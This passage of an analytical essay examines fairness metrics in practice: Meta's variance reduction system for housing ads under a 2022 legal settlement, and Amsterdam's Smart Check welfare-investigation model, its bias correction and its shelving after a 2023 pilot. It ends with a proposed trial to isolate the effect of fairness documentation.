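Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This weakens their measurement of variance, because the audiences of those ads would tend to look close to the target even if Meta had steered them all towards the wrong mix. The test still shows that the system substantially changes who sees an ad, in the expected direction.

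Ads that ran with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. A smaller gap does little to help someone looking for a flat if it comes entirely from showing the ad to fewer people.

Imana and colleagues also showed that this cost was avoidable. They split a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers could not easily do this themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender and they may not know users' race, but Meta could split the budget for them.

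### Whether variance suits housing ads

A metric that ignores clicks is sensible for housing, because past clicks may reflect which neighbourhoods people felt welcome in, and there is no record of who would have taken a flat if they had known about it. The metric's details are less convincing.

Meta's variance measure counts impressions instead of people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex. The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues used to estimate how ad sizes vary, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. A company allowed to miss the 10% limit on 19% of its ads could in theory leave most of what people see uncorrected. They do not claim that Meta did this, but the compliance reports would not rule it out.

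An ad can also pass under this formula when nobody in a small group sees it. Suppose 8% of an ad's eligible audience is Black and Meta shows the ad to no Black users. The other groups then receive an extra 8% of impressions between them, so the variance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08), or 8%. This is within the 10% limit, although the impact ratio for Black users is zero. Reporting each group's share alongside the variance would reveal the exclusion.

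Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, suggests that platforms ask users which economic opportunities they want to see and act on the answers, instead of judging relevance themselves. This would help people who are looking for a home now, whatever group they belong to. A fairness metric would still be useful for checking whether the platform acted on everyone's answers equally.

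### Publicity, the law and the written targets

Publicity alone had not solved the problem. Nearly six years before the 2022 settlement, ProPublica first reported that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude African Americans. ProPublica and other researchers kept finding problems after Facebook had promised to fix them. A private settlement in 2019 restricted how advertisers could target housing ads, but a later audit that Imana and colleagues cite still found demographic bias in Meta's audience tools. The 2022 settlement had more force because, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced at the time, it would have ended and the case would have gone to court if the government had found the new system inadequate.

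Meta voluntarily used the system for job and credit ads too, but the settlement's targets covered only housing ads. Because the company, the basic technology and the bad publicity were the same, comparing the three types of ads offers a rare clue about the effect of binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label.

| Label on the ad | Share of audience that was Black |
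|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The Black share of the eligible audience was an estimated 42%, so only the ads labelled as housing came within the 10% limit. This suggests that housing ads met the limit because their targets were legally binding. But the result comes from one ad with three repetitions, and Meta may have had other reasons for tuning the categories differently.

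The settlement sets out in writing a metric, a tolerance and deadlines, all agreed before Meta reported any results. This case does not show whether those terms would have worked without a court to enforce them. Meta could help answer this by publishing voluntary targets for job ads but not credit ads, applying the same system to both, and letting outsiders test both. If job ads improved more, publishing a target would have had some effect of its own.

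The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists reports only on results up to August 2024, covering less than half the time the system was due to run under the settlement. Meta promised in December 2023 to post further reports on its fairness page but has not updated that page since. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to declare sensitive ads, and the category that used to cover credit now covers financial products generally. The guide shows that the labels were in use shortly before the settlement's end date, but not whether the correction behind them continued afterwards or how well it worked.

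### A welfare model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam set itself a fairness target without a lawsuit. From about 2021 it developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The city's public entry for the system, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

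The city also disclosed its code and documentation to journalists who asked for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, analyses the model using results the city calculated for the journalists. The city kept the individual records private and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

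The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity. It learned from past investigations, so its label was a caseworker's judgement that an application deserved investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect people without Dutch nationality, the model would have seemed to treat those people more fairly than it did.

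The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden and that no group should bear more than its share. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The Aequitas tree leads to the same metric for a punitive system if the treatment of everyone in the group matters most.

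Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depended on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

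These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as deserving investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, equalising the city's metric would still leave honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants.

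The problem would be much smaller in everyday use. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so most live applicants are probably honest, and dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by all applicants gives almost the same result as dividing it by honest applicants. If the base rates in two groups were 5% and 8%, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rates would be 5.3% and 5.4%. The city's metric was therefore reasonable for the live system, but weaker for judging the model on data in which about half of the cases deserved investigation.

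### The correction and the live pilot

Before the model could affect anyone, the city ran it on about eleven months of applications and had experts check the ones it flagged. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city corrected this by giving more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal.

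The correction moved some of the unfairness elsewhere. The gap between groups in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, even if it can't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which improving one measure always worsens another. In this case, the city had changed the weights without giving the model better information.

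In the pilot, from June to August 2023, the model screened every new application and its decisions had real consequences. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before.

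Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the real caseload. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to some of the gaps. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 men and 12.2% of 1,000 women, a gap that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. A longer pilot could have settled this, but it would have exposed more people to a system that was already missing its goals.

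The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve Smart Check. In its description of the reporting project, the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the decision to the remaining biases. The pilot's poor detection record gave the city another reason, so the case does not show whether the city would have shelved an unfair system that caught more errors.

### Stopping as a result

Stopping Smart Check spared future applicants from its mistakes, a benefit that a study counting only improved error rates would miss. But the applications still needed screening, and the city's earlier test of the manual process had found biases there too, with women more likely than men to be wrongly investigated. Whether applicants were better off without the model depends on how caseworkers would have treated the same people that summer. The city can't know this because the model completely replaced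 caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

A better pilot would have randomly sent half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. Independent experts would then have checked a sample from each half, including unflagged applications, without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had screened them. This would have measured the effect of stopping and shown whether the bias against women was new.

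Documentation probably helped Amsterdam recognise failure. The city had written down its goals and fairness metric beforehand, so nobody could easily present more investigations as a success. Lighthouse Reports notes that Rotterdam, which also used a model to select welfare recipients for investigation, had never tested whether its model flagged some groups disproportionately. But Amsterdam learned what was wrong from the live results, and the model already had the same documentation when it looked fair enough to launch.

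The investigation was published in 2025, after the decision, so its publication can't have been the cause. But the journalists had asked for the city's records in January 2023, and officials who knew outsiders would examine the pilot may have been more careful. No court ordered the city to stop. Consultation with welfare recipients is another possible cause. The outcome alone can't confirm or rule it out, and the assessments on the register don't show how much influence recipients had over the metric.

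### Isolating the effect of documentation

Boyd's experiment isolated the effect of a datasheet by assigning it at random, but it recorded what engineers said instead of what a finished system did. The three cases measured real products or decisions, but none had a comparable group without the documents, so they cannot isolate the documents' effect.

The effects of documentation and measurement are especially hard to separate because organisations that write down a fairness target usually also test for it. An organisation may then fix a gap simply because the test revealed it. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning lenders to documentation alone, measurement alone, both, or neither.

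| | No written rationale | Written rationale, with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| No outside test during the trial | Usual practice | Effect of writing alone |
| Outside test results sent to the lender | Effect of measurement alone | Effect of both |

An independent team would measure every lender's approvals at the start and again after a year, but would share the first results only with lenders in the bottom row. It would also record which lenders withdrew their models and how those lenders decided on loans afterwards. Keeping the results private would remove the influence of publicity, and recruiting lenders under the same law would keep legal pressure roughly constant. If the lenders in the bottom right closed more of their gaps than those in the bottom left, the written rationale would have helped beyond measurement alone.

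Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose half of the lenders that only receive test results close a serious gap within a year, compared with 70% of those that also write a rationale. The researchers would need more than 90 lenders in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Raji and Buolamwini studied five companies, three that the first audit had named and two that it had not.
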